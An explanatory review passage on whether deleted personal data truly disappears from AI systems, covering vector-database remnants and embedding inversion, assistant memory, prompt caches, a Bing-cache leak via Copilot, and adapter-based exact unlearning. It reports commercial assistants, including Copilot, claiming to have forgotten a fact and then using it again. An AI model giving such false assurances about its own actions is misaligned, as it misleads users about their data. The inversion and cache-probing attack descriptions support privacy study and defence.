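*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker could recover from a vector database's files after records are deleted. The attacker has a copy of the storage, perhaps from a misconfigured cloud account or an old backup, but not the original text. The researchers put the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each up to 512 characters long, into three systems and then deleted 500 of the openings.

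In ChromaDB, a popular open-source vector database, requests for the deleted records returned nothing, but the database's size on disk hadn't changed. The library that manages ChromaDB's index has a function that returns any stored vector, even one marked as deleted. The researchers used it to extract all 500 deleted vectors, each practically identical to the original embedding.

The other two systems provide weaker evidence. FAISS is a search library, and the type of index tested does not support deletion and raises an error if it is attempted, so the researchers treated 500 of its vectors as deleted. An operator using such an index has to build deletion some other way, but the test does not show a deletion command leaving data behind. Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, but a database that writes tombstones first and cleans up later would also grow at that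 stage. The researchers could not read Weaviate's storage format and never extracted a vector from it. The claim that deleted vectors remain extractable therefore depends on the ChromaDB test, although nothing suggests that ChromaDB is unusual in marking records as deleted before removing them.

The researchers then ran Vec2Text on the deleted vectors, without training it further. They tried it on several collections:

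- **Biographies.** From 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5 per cent of personal names, 46.4 per cent of places and 6.2 per cent of organisations.
- **Synthetic clinical records.** From 1,000 computer-generated records, it recovered 49.9 per cent of patients' surnames, 28.0 per cent of diagnoses and 3.4 per cent of drugs. It recovered no dates of birth or medical record numbers.
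- **Real intensive-care notes.** From 100 records it recovered almost nothing, with a ROUGE-L score below 0.01.

A place name in a reconstruction might be a lucky guess, or it might also occur in records that nobody deleted. To rule out the second possibility, the researchers selected the 50 deleted Wikipedia records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. Vec2Text recovered some information from nine of them, or 18 per cent. This is the most important figure for semantic deletion because, within the database, only the leftover vectors could have supplied that information. Some of it may still have come from the corrector, which was trained on Wikipedia text, perhaps including some of the same articles.

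The surname result has a better control. When the researchers fed 200 lists of random numbers to Vec2Text, it produced a person's name in 42 per cent of cases but never a patient's actual surname. Recovering half of the surnames in the synthetic records is far above that baseline. The 73.4 per cent recovery rate for gender is less impressive because a guess would often be right.

The Wikipedia reconstructions had a ROUGE-L score of 0.207, which the researchers compared with zero for encrypted vectors. But Vec2Text still scored 0.073 when they added so much noise to the embeddings that nothing of the original remained, because any fluent English paragraph shares some words with any other. Having the deleted vector therefore raised the score by about 0.13. Many databases round the numbers in each vector to save memory. In the researchers' compression tests, rounding each number to a single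 bit left a score of 0.123, which is 59 per cent of the original score but only about 37 per cent of the gain over 0.073. Rounding to 8 bits, which is much more common, preserved about 90 per cent of the gain.

Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute the failure on intensive-care notes to a corrector that had never learned medical language. That can't be the whole explanation, because Morris and colleagues recovered 89 per cent of names from similar notes with models that had likewise learned from Wikipedia. The notes Morris used were only 32 tokens long, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Training the corrector further on 43,324 medical examples raised the score to 0.077, and a wider search raised it to 0.232 on the records the researchers retained. A weak result today doesn't mean deleted vectors are permanently protected, since an attacker can keep a stolen copy and wait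 for a better corrector.

The researchers' test doesn't support their further conclusion that an attacker needn't know which embedding model the victim used. They took texts reconstructed from GTR-base vectors and found that these were also similar to the originals when measured with three other models. This shows that the reconstructions were good, but not that the attack works on another model's vectors. When they tried vectors from an OpenAI model, the score was 0.020. Zero2Text and ZSinvert, a 2025 method, both avoid training for a particular target. Either might make the attack work on other models' vectors, but the experiment used neither.

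Images left even clearer traces. The researchers stored 4,324 photographs of 158 people, deleted 158 of the photographs and compared the vectors left behind with those still in use. They identified the right person 99 per cent of the time. The method required other photographs of the same people, which an attacker could often find online.

The attack on text is also fast. A single pass through the corrector took about 31 milliseconds per record and gave nearly the full score, so one graphics processor could work through a million deleted vectors in under nine hours. The clinic can also use the extraction step to check whether a deleted record is really gone. If it embeds Marsh's note again before discarding the text, it can search the raw index files for a matching vector after the deletion. An ordinary user of the assistant can't run this check, because the database correctly returns nothing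 for a deleted record.

### Encrypting a vector when deleting it

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a version of cryptographic erasure as a defence. When a deletion request arrives, the software encrypts the affected vectors and destroys the key. It processed 500 vectors in 2.5 milliseconds, and Vec2Text recovered no names or diagnoses from the encrypted vectors. The reported ROUGE-L score was 0.000, lower than for pure noise. The attack probably produced no text because 768 numbers made of random bytes nearly always include at least one invalid value. The protection comes from the encryption, not from these invalid values, so a better corrector would not weaken it.

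However, encrypting a vector only when it is deleted loses the main advantage of cryptographic erasure, which is that destroying the key also makes backup copies unreadable. An HNSW search needs the plain numbers to calculate distances. If the index files hold plain vectors until deletion, earlier backups hold them too, and those copies stay readable after a key created for the deletion is destroyed. Overwriting the vector with zeros would protect the current file just as well.

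The researchers concede that vectors copied before the key is destroyed stay readable. Yet they give a full rebuild of the index the same score as no defence, 0.207, because an attacker might have copied the old file first. That attacker would also defeat the encryption. An attacker who arrives after the deletion will find no deleted vectors to invert if the operator has rebuilt the index and erased the old file.

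Encrypted vectors also remain as nodes in the graph, now with meaningless positions, and the share of correct results in the top ten fell to 90.4 per cent. The system issues a digitally signed record of each deletion for auditors. The signature proves that the operator claimed at a certain time to have changed the key, but an operator with a secret copy could sign the same claim. An honest operator can also leave a key recoverable by mistake, because SQLite, a widely used small database, keeps deleted keys readable in its file unless the software overwrites them.

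They also tested two defences for vectors still in use. Multiplying every vector by a secret matrix, which rotates them all without changing the distances between them, lowered the reconstruction score to 0.073, the same as for noise. But the server has to keep the matrix, and an intruder who found it could reverse the rotation and recover the full score. Adding noise at the mildest level tested lowered the score to 0.083, which left almost nothing for the attacker, but it also left only 56 per cent of the correct results in the top ten. Morris and colleagues found a much better trade-off, though they measured search quality differently, by how well the results served whole search tasks.

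### Whether a deleted record still shapes the results

The attacks described so far require the database's files. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026), another paper co-written by Chakraborttii, claims that a deleted record leaves a trace that anyone with ordinary query access can detect. The argument is that inserting Marsh's note into an HNSW graph changes the links around it, and hiding the note later doesn't restore the links that would have existed without it. The assistant might therefore retrieve different notes for other questions, so the deleted record would still influence its answers.

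To measure this, they generated 500 short records about invented people and stored them in ChromaDB. They chose 18 target records and built the index with three different random settings, which gave 54 trials. In each trial they found a query that returned the target in first place and saved the top five results. They then deleted the target, repeated the query and averaged the five embeddings in each list of results. They call the distance between the two averages drift.

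The median drift was 0.1522. As a control, the researchers deleted a different record from the same group of similar records but outside the top five, and the median drift was 0.0412. Deleting the target caused the larger drift in 53 of the 54 trials. The researchers take this as evidence that the target's influence remained in the database, even though the database never returned the target again.

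But if a list contained the target before the deletion, the other four results remain and a new record takes fifth place. The average then shifts by one fifth of the distance between the deleted record and its replacement. For vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, that distance is √(2 − 2c), so the expected drift is √(2 − 2c) / 5. The drift is 0.1522 if c is about 0.71, which is an unremarkable similarity for two records in a collection like this, so it can be explained without leftover links.

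The control can't rule this explanation out, because it removes a record that was never on the list. A perfect search would then return the same five results as before, whereas deleting a listed record must change them. The drift of 0.0412 in the control is more puzzling, because simple replacement doesn't account for it. It may reflect changed routes through the graph, and it would have been worth investigating.

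The researchers' own tests of countermeasures support the same interpretation. When they rebuilt the whole index from the remaining 499 records, they measured exactly the same drift, 0.1522. They conclude that a rebuild cannot restore the layout that would have existed if the target had never been inserted. But the rebuilt index already has that layout, apart from chance differences in how the software builds the graph, because the target shaped none of its links. Drift that remains after the rebuild therefore measures the target's absence rather than a trace of its presence.

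The proposed repair method reportedly reduced the drift to 0.0012. If drift was measured in the same way, the results after the deletion were almost identical to the results before it, when the target was at the top of the list. The replacement would need a cosine similarity of about 0.99998 to the deleted record, which makes it practically a duplicate. A repair that keeps the results as they were with the record present would fail the never-stored standard.

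A fair test would compare two indexes. One would be built from all 500 records, with the target then deleted. The other would be built from only the remaining 499, in the same order and with the same random settings. If both return the same lists for the same queries, the deleted record has no influence on the results that a user could detect. If the lists differ, the researchers would need to measure how much two indexes that never held the target differ when only their random settings change, because HNSW searches are approximate. A larger difference than that would show that the deleted record still affects the results.

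Deleted vectors may well still affect search results. In the experiment that deleted 80 per cent of a million vectors, searches that could pass through nodes marked as deleted found more of the correct results than searches of a rebuilt graph. The two must have returned different lists for some queries, and the deleted nodes were still helping searches reach other records. But this is the combined effect of 800,000 deletions, and it reveals nothing obvious about any one of them.

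The evidence on small numbers of deletions is thin. Chakraborttii and colleagues isolated 50 vectors in an index of 1,000 and compared hiding them with removing them. They report that 95 per cent of the result lists differed. But they aimed their queries directly at the deleted vectors, and a system that fetches ten results and hides one will return nine, while a system that has removed the vector will return ten. Searches took 34.8 microseconds with the vectors hidden and 33.3 with them removed, a difference that ordinary network delays would mask. Mukkuzhi and colleagues measured a delay of 15.69 milliseconds in commercial cloud databases after deletions. That is about 450 times as long as an entire search in the smaller test, so skipping a hidden node is unlikely to be the main cause.

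## Assistant memories and caches that outlive a deletion request

Suppose the clinic has deleted Elena Marsh's note and rebuilt its vector index without it. The assistant may still hold text that a model wrote after reading the note, such as the memory entry that she should not drive. The assistant's software, the company that runs the model and any search engine the assistant uses also keep temporary copies to save time. A command to delete the note affects none of these unless someone has recorded where they came from.

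### Asking an assistant to forget

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examines whether assistants with long-term memory can forget something on request. Ohrimenko tried three commercial products in August 2026. ChatGPT brought up a fact again immediately after she asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot deleted a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but later used the fact again because it was still in the original conversation.

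Google's Gemini lets users delete single messages. Ohrimenko told it that she lived in Paris, asked about rivers, swimming and museums, and then deleted the two exchanges that named the city. The remaining messages still advised against swimming in the Seine and recommended the Louvre. When she asked Gemini to write a job application that included her preferred city, it chose Paris. These single demonstrations show that such failures happen, but not how often.

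OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that to remove a remembered fact, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat that first mentioned it, then clear the fact from the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Asking ChatGPT in a chat to delete the fact is not enough. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to raise the subject but does not delete the source information. Users can't easily check that a fact is gone, because the memory summary omits some details and the sources listed under an answer may be incomplete.

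### Following a diagnosis through a conversation

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have type 2 diabetes, and later asks what to cook this week. The software adds the diabetes message to the question, and the model plans seven dinners. The user then mentions that their sister, who is visiting on Friday, can't eat nuts. From the dinner plan and the message about the sister, the model writes a summary for future conversations: "Low-sugar meals. Sister allergic to nuts." The next day, it uses the summary to write a shopping list for Friday. The diagnosis has influenced a chain of texts:

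diabetes message → dinner plan → summary → shopping list

If the user deletes only the first message, the other three items remain. The phrase "low-sugar meals" is evidence, though not proof, that someone has diabetes, and the dinner plan may well name the disease.

A provenance graph records this chain. Each stored item is a node. Whenever the model writes something, the software adds a link to the new item from every item in the model's context, which is its input text. Ohrimenko defines the dependence set of a message as the message itself, everything the model wrote with that message in its context, everything it wrote with those texts in its context, and so on. Her prototype, DeLLM, finds this set by following the links forward from the deleted message, then deletes everything in it.

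| Stored item | Written from | What DeLLM's rule does | Useful content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes message | Typed by the user | Deletes it | None, as the user wanted it gone |
| Question about cooking | Typed by the user | Keeps it | None |
| Dinner plan | Diabetes message and cooking question | Deletes it | Seven dinner ideas |
| Message about the sister | Typed by the user | Keeps it | None |
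| Summary | Dinner plan and message about the sister | Deletes it | The reminder about nuts |
| Request for a shopping list | Typed by the user | Keeps it | None |
| Shopping list | Summary and request | Deletes it | The list for Friday |

The reminder about nuts is easy to restore, because the software can write a new summary from the remaining items, as Ohrimenko proposes. The dinner plan is harder to replace, because an assistant without the diabetes diagnosis has no basis for suggesting low-sugar dishes. The user may have wanted to remove the diagnosis but keep the dinners. The graph can't separate the two, because it records which items the model received but not how they affected its output.

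Ohrimenko mentions milder rules, such as deleting only what the model wrote directly from the deleted message. In this example, that would remove the dinner plan but leave "low-sugar meals" in the summary. She also suggests showing users every affected item before they confirm a deletion. This seems better here, since only the user knows whether the dinner plan is worth keeping.

The graph also has no links from the assistant's replies to what the user types next. If the user had read the plan and asked which dinner was best for their blood sugar, DeLLM would keep that question after deleting the diagnosis.

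Recording links helps little if everything is linked. Chat software commonly puts the latest messages into every prompt, so each reply depends on the one before, and deleting an early message would mean deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM instead gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the user's question. This sometimes leaves out the message that contains the answer. On 100 existing conversations, GPT-4.1 nano answered 79 per cent of questions correctly with DeLLM and 84 per cent with the whole conversation in the prompt. On a much longer collection of facts, DeLLM did better, with 89 per cent against 68, probably because the prompt contained less irrelevant text.

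### What the assistants still knew

Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with an assistant with ordinary memory, built with the LangChain software library, and with a model with no memory. She used two small OpenAI models. In one test, 100 invented people each told the assistant ten facts about themselves and later asked it to remove one. In the other, she gave the assistant 440 facts about 22 fictional authors from TOFU, a benchmark for machine unlearning, and asked it to remove the 40 about two of them. She used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that each system answered correctly.

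| Test and model | Ordinary memory, before the request | Ordinary memory, after the request | DeLLM, after the request | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, GPT-4.1 nano | 100 | 96 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Invented people, GPT-5 nano | 100 | 98.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Fictional authors, GPT-4.1 nano | 75 | 70 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Fictional authors, GPT-5 nano | 89 | 95 | 37.5 | 35 |

The model without memory serves as the comparison because it never stored the facts. It got about a third of the author questions right by guessing, so DeLLM's 37.5 per cent on those questions does not mean that the facts survived. The gap between 37.5 and 35 per cent is about one answer in 40.

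The assistants with ordinary memory kept almost everything. GPT-5 nano answered more author questions correctly after the requests than before. Ohrimenko attributes this to each request repeating the fact to be forgotten, which put it closer to the later question in the model's context.

The high figures for ordinary memory are partly a result of the test's design. Ohrimenko instructed the model to remove things from the conversation when asked, but the software apparently kept supplying the old messages, so the model could only avoid using them. The experiment shows that asking a model to forget doesn't delete its records. It doesn't measure how often the models claimed to have forgotten, so the evidence for false assurances comes from the demonstrations with commercial products.

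A simpler way to delete is to remove every message whose embedding is similar enough to the unwanted fact. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people. When she removed messages with a cosine similarity above 0.2, the assistant still answered 9 per cent of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep fell from 100 to 86 per cent. A threshold of 0.1 matched DeLLM's deletion rate but cut accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep to 25.8 per cent. A threshold that suited one set of conversations also worked poorly on another.

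DeLLM kept its accuracy on the remaining facts at 100 per cent in the test with invented people, but this was almost guaranteed. The questions concerned facts that the users had typed themselves, and the graph never deletes one user message because of another. It does delete the assistant's replies, such as the dinner plan, but the test didn't measure how many useful replies were lost. Ameur and colleagues give a better idea of that loss because they counted the memory entries destroyed by forgetting. They found large losses when the model summarised whole sessions.

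Ohrimenko's definition also accepts a soft delete, and even the rows that DeLLM really deletes from its PostgreSQL database have to wait for VACUUM.

### Stored answers and prompt caches

A cache holds only what the software can fetch or compute again, so an operator can clear it without permanently losing anything. The simplest kind stores finished answers. If two receptionists ask the clinic's assistant the same question about Marsh, the software can return the first answer again without running the model. Some versions also compare embeddings, so that a differently worded question can get the same stored answer. The operator decides how long answers are kept. To delete only the answers based on Marsh's note, the operator needs a record of which notes went into each answer. Without that record, the operator can clear the whole cache, but the software then has to compute the answers again.

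Prompt caches are less visible to the clinic because the company that runs the model manages them. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token, and uses them when it processes later tokens. If many prompts begin with the same 20 pages, the provider can save the keys and values for those pages and reuse them. OpenAI explains that the model still generates a new answer each time. The model can answer questions about Marsh's note from the saved results, so they must hold much of its content, even though the cache doesn't contain the text itself.

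Most providers delete these caches within minutes or hours:

- **Anthropic.** According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an entry lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at a higher price. The five minutes start again whenever a request uses the entry.
- **Amazon.** AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives a lifetime of five minutes for many models, which also restarts with each use.
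- **Microsoft.** On its Azure service, Microsoft typically clears entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. An extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours.
- **OpenAI.** For GPT-5.6 and later models, developers can choose a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours. The maximum is 24 hours, whereas OpenAI originally removed every entry within an hour of its last use.

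Use can renew a cache entry, so a busy one may last much longer than five minutes. But a new prompt can reuse saved results only as far as its text exactly matches the earlier prompt from the start. Once the clinic stops sending Marsh's note, the results computed from it expire, unless someone continues an old conversation that still contains the note, which can keep renewing the entry for as long as the conversation goes on.

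Clearing a particular entry on demand is much harder, and OpenAI offers no way to do it manually. Entries sit on whichever machines handled the requests, and the provider has no reason to label them with patients' names. To find every entry affected by Marsh's note, someone would need to know the exact beginning of each prompt that included it. Expiry only requires the software to check each entry's age, and waiting a day is good enough for most deletion requests.

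Until a cache entry expires, someone using the same account might be able to confirm a guess about its contents by submitting a likely prompt and checking whether the provider reports reusing saved results. OpenAI suggests using separate cache keys for different customers to help prevent this. The guess must match the whole beginning of the prompt, at least 1,024 tokens for newer models, so the method would suit an attacker who already knows almost all of the text, such as everything in a standard form except the diagnosis.

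### Private code that Copilot could still read

Search engines also save copies of web pages, and the person who removes a page usually doesn't control when those copies disappear. *Wayback Copilot* (2025), by the security company Lasso, reports that Microsoft's Copilot could show Lasso's researchers code from one of the company's private repositories (collections of project files) on GitHub. Lasso had briefly made the repository public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved its pages. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but didn't return its contents.

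The researchers then listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, checked which were no longer accessible, and searched Bing for saved pages. They recovered data from Bing's cache for 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including more than 300 private keys, access tokens and other secrets. The researchers describe retrieving contents through Copilot in only two cases, so it is uncertain how many of the repositories Copilot could reproduce.

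Lasso reported the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low severity but removed the links to saved pages from Bing's results and closed public access to the site that served them. Lasso wrote in its research post that this happened within two weeks, but its press statement dates the change to January 2025 (Lasso, 2025). Copilot could still read the saved pages afterward. Lasso's researchers used it to retrieve code from a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, even though GitHub no longer showed the repository and Microsoft had taken legal action against the group behind the tool.

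Microsoft's change was a logical deletion, which hid the stored pages from people using Bing but left Copilot able to retrieve them. A search engine normally updates or drops a saved page on its own schedule, after its crawler finds that the original has changed or been removed. Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace or revoke their exposed keys, which makes the saved copies useless, but Marsh can't replace or revoke a diagnosis.

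### Summaries written from older summaries

An assistant's memory normally has no expiry date, so whether it survives a deletion depends on how the software updates it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two designs for its assistant, Claude. The older one summarizes a user's conversations, updates the summary every 24 hours and drops deleted conversations from it. The newer one saves separate topics during a conversation and keeps them after the user deletes the conversation. Users can read the topics and delete them one by one. By default, the newer design doesn't save health information, but it might treat "low-sugar meals" as an ordinary preference and save it.

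In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process draws on many conversations and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went there in July 2026. These revisions keep the memory current but can make it hard to trace where a statement came from.

Suppose that software rewrites its memory each night from the previous night's version and the day's conversations. A user mentions diabetes on day 3 and asks for its deletion on day 100. Every version from night 3 on depends on that conversation. By day 100, the memory may include a line, drawn from a dozen conversations, about the user liking simple cooking and avoiding desserts. A provenance graph would mark every version from night 3 on for deletion, which is correct but leaves the software with almost no memory of the user. A cleaner removal would start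 from the night 2 version and rewrite the 97 versions from nights 3 to 99 without the deleted conversation. This is possible only if the software has kept the night 2 version and all the other conversations since then.

A summary rewritten in this way resembles a model's weights more than a copy of a document. Training also changes the same numbers repeatedly, so no item is stored separately, and reliably removing one can mean returning to an earlier state and repeating the later training. Summaries are still far easier to correct because they are short enough to read and quick to rewrite. A user who sees "avoids desserts" can delete the phrase, but may not think to if they have forgotten where it came from.

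An operator can avoid the long chain of summaries by writing each new one from the original conversations, as Anthropic's older design appears to do. This takes more computation as the history grows, but after a deletion the software only has to write one new summary from the remaining conversations.

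## Adapters and other model parts that can be detached

Training normally mixes one document's influence into weights that every other document has also shaped. Developers can avoid this by keeping whatever a model learns from certain data in separate weights from the start. Deleting those weights then leaves a model that was never trained on the data, a result researchers call exact unlearning. The clinic's adapter for drafting letters is the simplest example.

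### How an adapter stays separate

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A single matrix in a mid-sized model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix W<sub>0</sub> unchanged and learns a correction to add to it:

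W = W<sub>0</sub> + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, multiplying them gives a matrix the same size as W<sub>0</sub>. But B and A together contain only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many as W<sub>0</sub>. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections.

An adapter usually corrects many matrices. At rank 16, an adapter for all the main matrices of a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million numbers, which take up about 80 megabytes at two bytes each. The clinic's software loads this file together with the base model. If the clinic deletes the file, W<sub>0</sub> still has exactly the numbers it had before. Elena Marsh's note never changed the base model, so nobody has to work out its effect there. The clinic still has to deal with backups and leftover bytes, as it would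 for any other file.

Detaching an adapter removes information only if the information is in the adapter. *BLADE* (2026) instead uses an adapter to hold the changes that make a model behave as if it had forgotten something. The unwanted knowledge is still in the base model, and switching off the adapter makes it accessible again.

### How much an adapter remembers

A small adapter file can hold a lot of personal data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on sequences of random tokens. Knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict random tokens, so any improvement must come from memory. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained all the weights of the same small model. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model could hold at least 80 million bits,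 although the largest model they tested had 1.5 billion weights. At about three bits per token of ordinary prose, that would be enough for more than 250,000 notes of 100 tokens each.

Fine-tuning for a real task uses only part of this capacity. In another experiment, the researchers planted invented eight-digit identification numbers in the training examples. When a number appeared once, the adapter stored on average 4.5 of its 26.4 bits, equivalent to narrowing 90 million possibilities to about 4 million. When it appeared 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits, leaving about six possibilities. There are far fewer possible diagnoses than eight-digit numbers, so a few bits may be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

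The training method also affects what an adapter stores. An adapter trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces, stored none of the planted secrets. The model almost never guessed a secret, so it was almost never rewarded for one.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that fine-tuning with adapters led to much less copying of training data than training all the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had them generate 1,000 texts and ran a plagiarism detector on the results. When they trained all the weights and repeated each paper 20 times, the detector found paraphrased training data in more than half of the texts, but with adapters it found almost none. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) also reports that models memorised less with adapters than with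 full fine-tuning. In that study, three organisations trained a model together on medical, legal and financial text without pooling their data.

Wang and Li probably found so little for two reasons. They attached their adapters only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Tan and colleagues found that adapters there store less than adapters of the same size on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately (0.53 versus 2.27 bits per number in one model). Wang and Li also let the models generate text freely, whereas Tan and colleagues asked for each secret directly. Someone looking for Marsh's diagnosis would type her name, so a low rate of accidental copying is weak evidence of what that person could find.

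### An adapter for each person

The clinic trained a single adapter on all its patients' notes. To remove Marsh's notes, it would have to delete that adapter and train a new one on the other patients' notes. This takes far less compute than pretraining, but may still take too much to repeat for every removal request. The clinic could instead train a separate adapter for each patient.

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes such a system, built at Microsoft AI. Each user has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that contains a rank-4 adapter and settings for the user's preferred style and subjects. The base model and a set of shared adapters never learn from users' data, so deleting the folder removes everything the system learned about that user.

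To check this, the researchers generated answers without loading the folder and compared their word frequencies with those of stored answers from the unpersonalised model. The test allowed twice the normal random variation, and 82 per cent of comparisons passed for one base model and 89 per cent for another. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so the failures can only come from the randomness in how language models generate text. When the test allowed three times the normal variation, the pass rates rose to 97 and 99 per cent.

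The test therefore mainly shows that checking a deletion by looking at outputs is unreliable. An auditor with access to the files could compare the base model's weights with the original release. If every number matches, no user's data has changed them. A match would not rule out a stolen copy of the folder, which is a serious risk because the folder holds everything the system has learned about a person and is easy to move. Schneider and colleagues warn that a thief could load it into a downloaded copy of the base model.

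They tested the design on only four invented users, and an operator can't add it to a model that has already been trained on people's data. They also suggest improving the shared adapters with users' conversations under differential privacy. This would weaken the guarantee because, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*, differential privacy keeps each person's influence on a model small but does not eliminate it.

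### Merged adapters and reused outputs

Operators sometimes merge an adapter into the base model by calculating W<sub>0</sub> + BA once and storing only the result, which makes the model simpler to run. The merge can be reversed, apart from small rounding errors, as long as someone has kept W<sub>0</sub> or can subtract BA. Further training after the merge makes it irreversible.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 2 and the adapter adds 0.5, so the merged weight is 2.5. The clinic then trains the merged model on new data, which moves the weight halfway towards 4, to 3.25. Subtracting the adapter's 0.5 now gives 2.75. But if the adapter had never existed, the same training would have moved the weight from 2 to 3. The 0.25 difference is a trace of the adapter's data that subtraction can't remove. It remains because every training update depends on all the updates before it, as Bourtoule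 and colleagues explain. To remove it, the clinic would have to return to W<sub>0</sub> and repeat the later training.

Subtraction does work if all the training happens before the merge. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model for each user and added the weight changes together, merging up to 2,500 copies. These were whole models, but the same arithmetic applies to adapters. Each user's contribution remains one term in a sum, so the operator can subtract it without changing the others. In a test with 500 Twitter users, removing users this way took about 250 times less computation than retraining on the remaining users' data after each request.

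To save space, Kuo and colleagues discard the separate copies after merging. When a user asks for deletion, they retrain that user's copy to find out what to subtract. This works only if they repeat the training exactly, with the same data, software and hardware. A clinic using this method would therefore have to remove Marsh's contribution from the model before it deleted her note.

Deleting an adapter also doesn't affect text the model has already written with it. Suppose the clinic's software supplier collects letters the assistant drafted and uses them to train its next model. Some of those letters mention Marsh's epilepsy, and the new model's weights now depend on them. The clinic can delete its adapter, but it doesn't control the supplier's model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that a removal request may have to cover external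 copies and anything derived from the information. They add that an outside company's acknowledgement of a request doesn't prove it has removed anything.

### Splitting the training data into shards

Many models need to learn from a large group of people at once, and a separate adapter for each person would learn too little. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a compromise called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. If someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data.

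The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. A random deletion misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so k deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)<sup>k</sup>. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)<sup>k</sup>)

This formula applies when the developer collects the k requests and handles them together. A developer who handles each request as it arrives retrains one shard every time, even if they retrained the same shard the day before. The table shows how much retraining each approach requires with 20 shards, as a percentage of retraining everything once.

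| Deletions | Expected shards affected | Cost if handled together | Cost if handled one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% | 250% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% | 500% |

Collecting 50 erasure requests and handling them together takes much less computation than handling them separately, but the first person may wait a long time, and the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay. Sharding saves only 8 per cent of the computation needed to retrain everything when all 50 requests are in one batch.

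Slicing shortens retraining a little further. The developer feeds each shard to its model in stages and saves a copy of the weights before each new stage. To delete an item from the fourth stage, the developer retrains from the copy saved after the third. For a single request, this makes retraining at most about 1.5 times as fast on average, because an item is just as likely to be in an early stage as in a late one.

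With more shards, each deletion requires less retraining, but each model learns from less data. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks, including reading house numbers in photographs. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 image categories, they lost about 19 points. Starting every model from the same pretrained network greatly reduced the loss in accuracy. On another set of photographs, ten models that started this way lost only about 4 points.

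Sharded adapters on a shared base model have the same advantage, since the base model can already process the language. The clinic could train 20 adapters, each on a twentieth of its patients, and combine their predictions. It would have to keep each patient's notes in a single shard. If it divided the notes by date instead, Marsh's might end up in all 20 shards, and her request alone would require retraining every adapter.

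Retraining takes time, and until it finishes the operator must either run the service without the affected part or keep using data it should have removed. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) designed adapters that let an operator remove data without immediate retraining, described in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They train the adapter weights in one layer of the model on the first slice of data, those in the next layer on the first two slices, and so on. If a deletion request concerns the third slice, the operator switches off the adapter weights from the third layer onwards. The adapter weights in the first two layers can stay because they were not trained on that slice.

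A deletion from the first slice would disable the whole adapter. The method therefore trains several versions with the slices in different orders. With three slices, the orders could be 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1. A deletion from slice 1 makes the first version useless, but the third loses only its last layer, so the operator switches to that one. The method requires extra training before the service starts, and it handles only deletions from the fine-tuning data.

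### Withdrawing an expert from FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to much larger blocks of data. It describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, designed so that organisations can contribute to it without handing over their data, and can withdraw later.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. In most such models, the experts and the router train together on all the data. FlexOlmo's developers first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner then takes a copy, adds a new expert beside the public one and trains the new expert on its own data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every new expert trains alongside the same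 public expert, the new experts can also work with one another, although they have never trained together.

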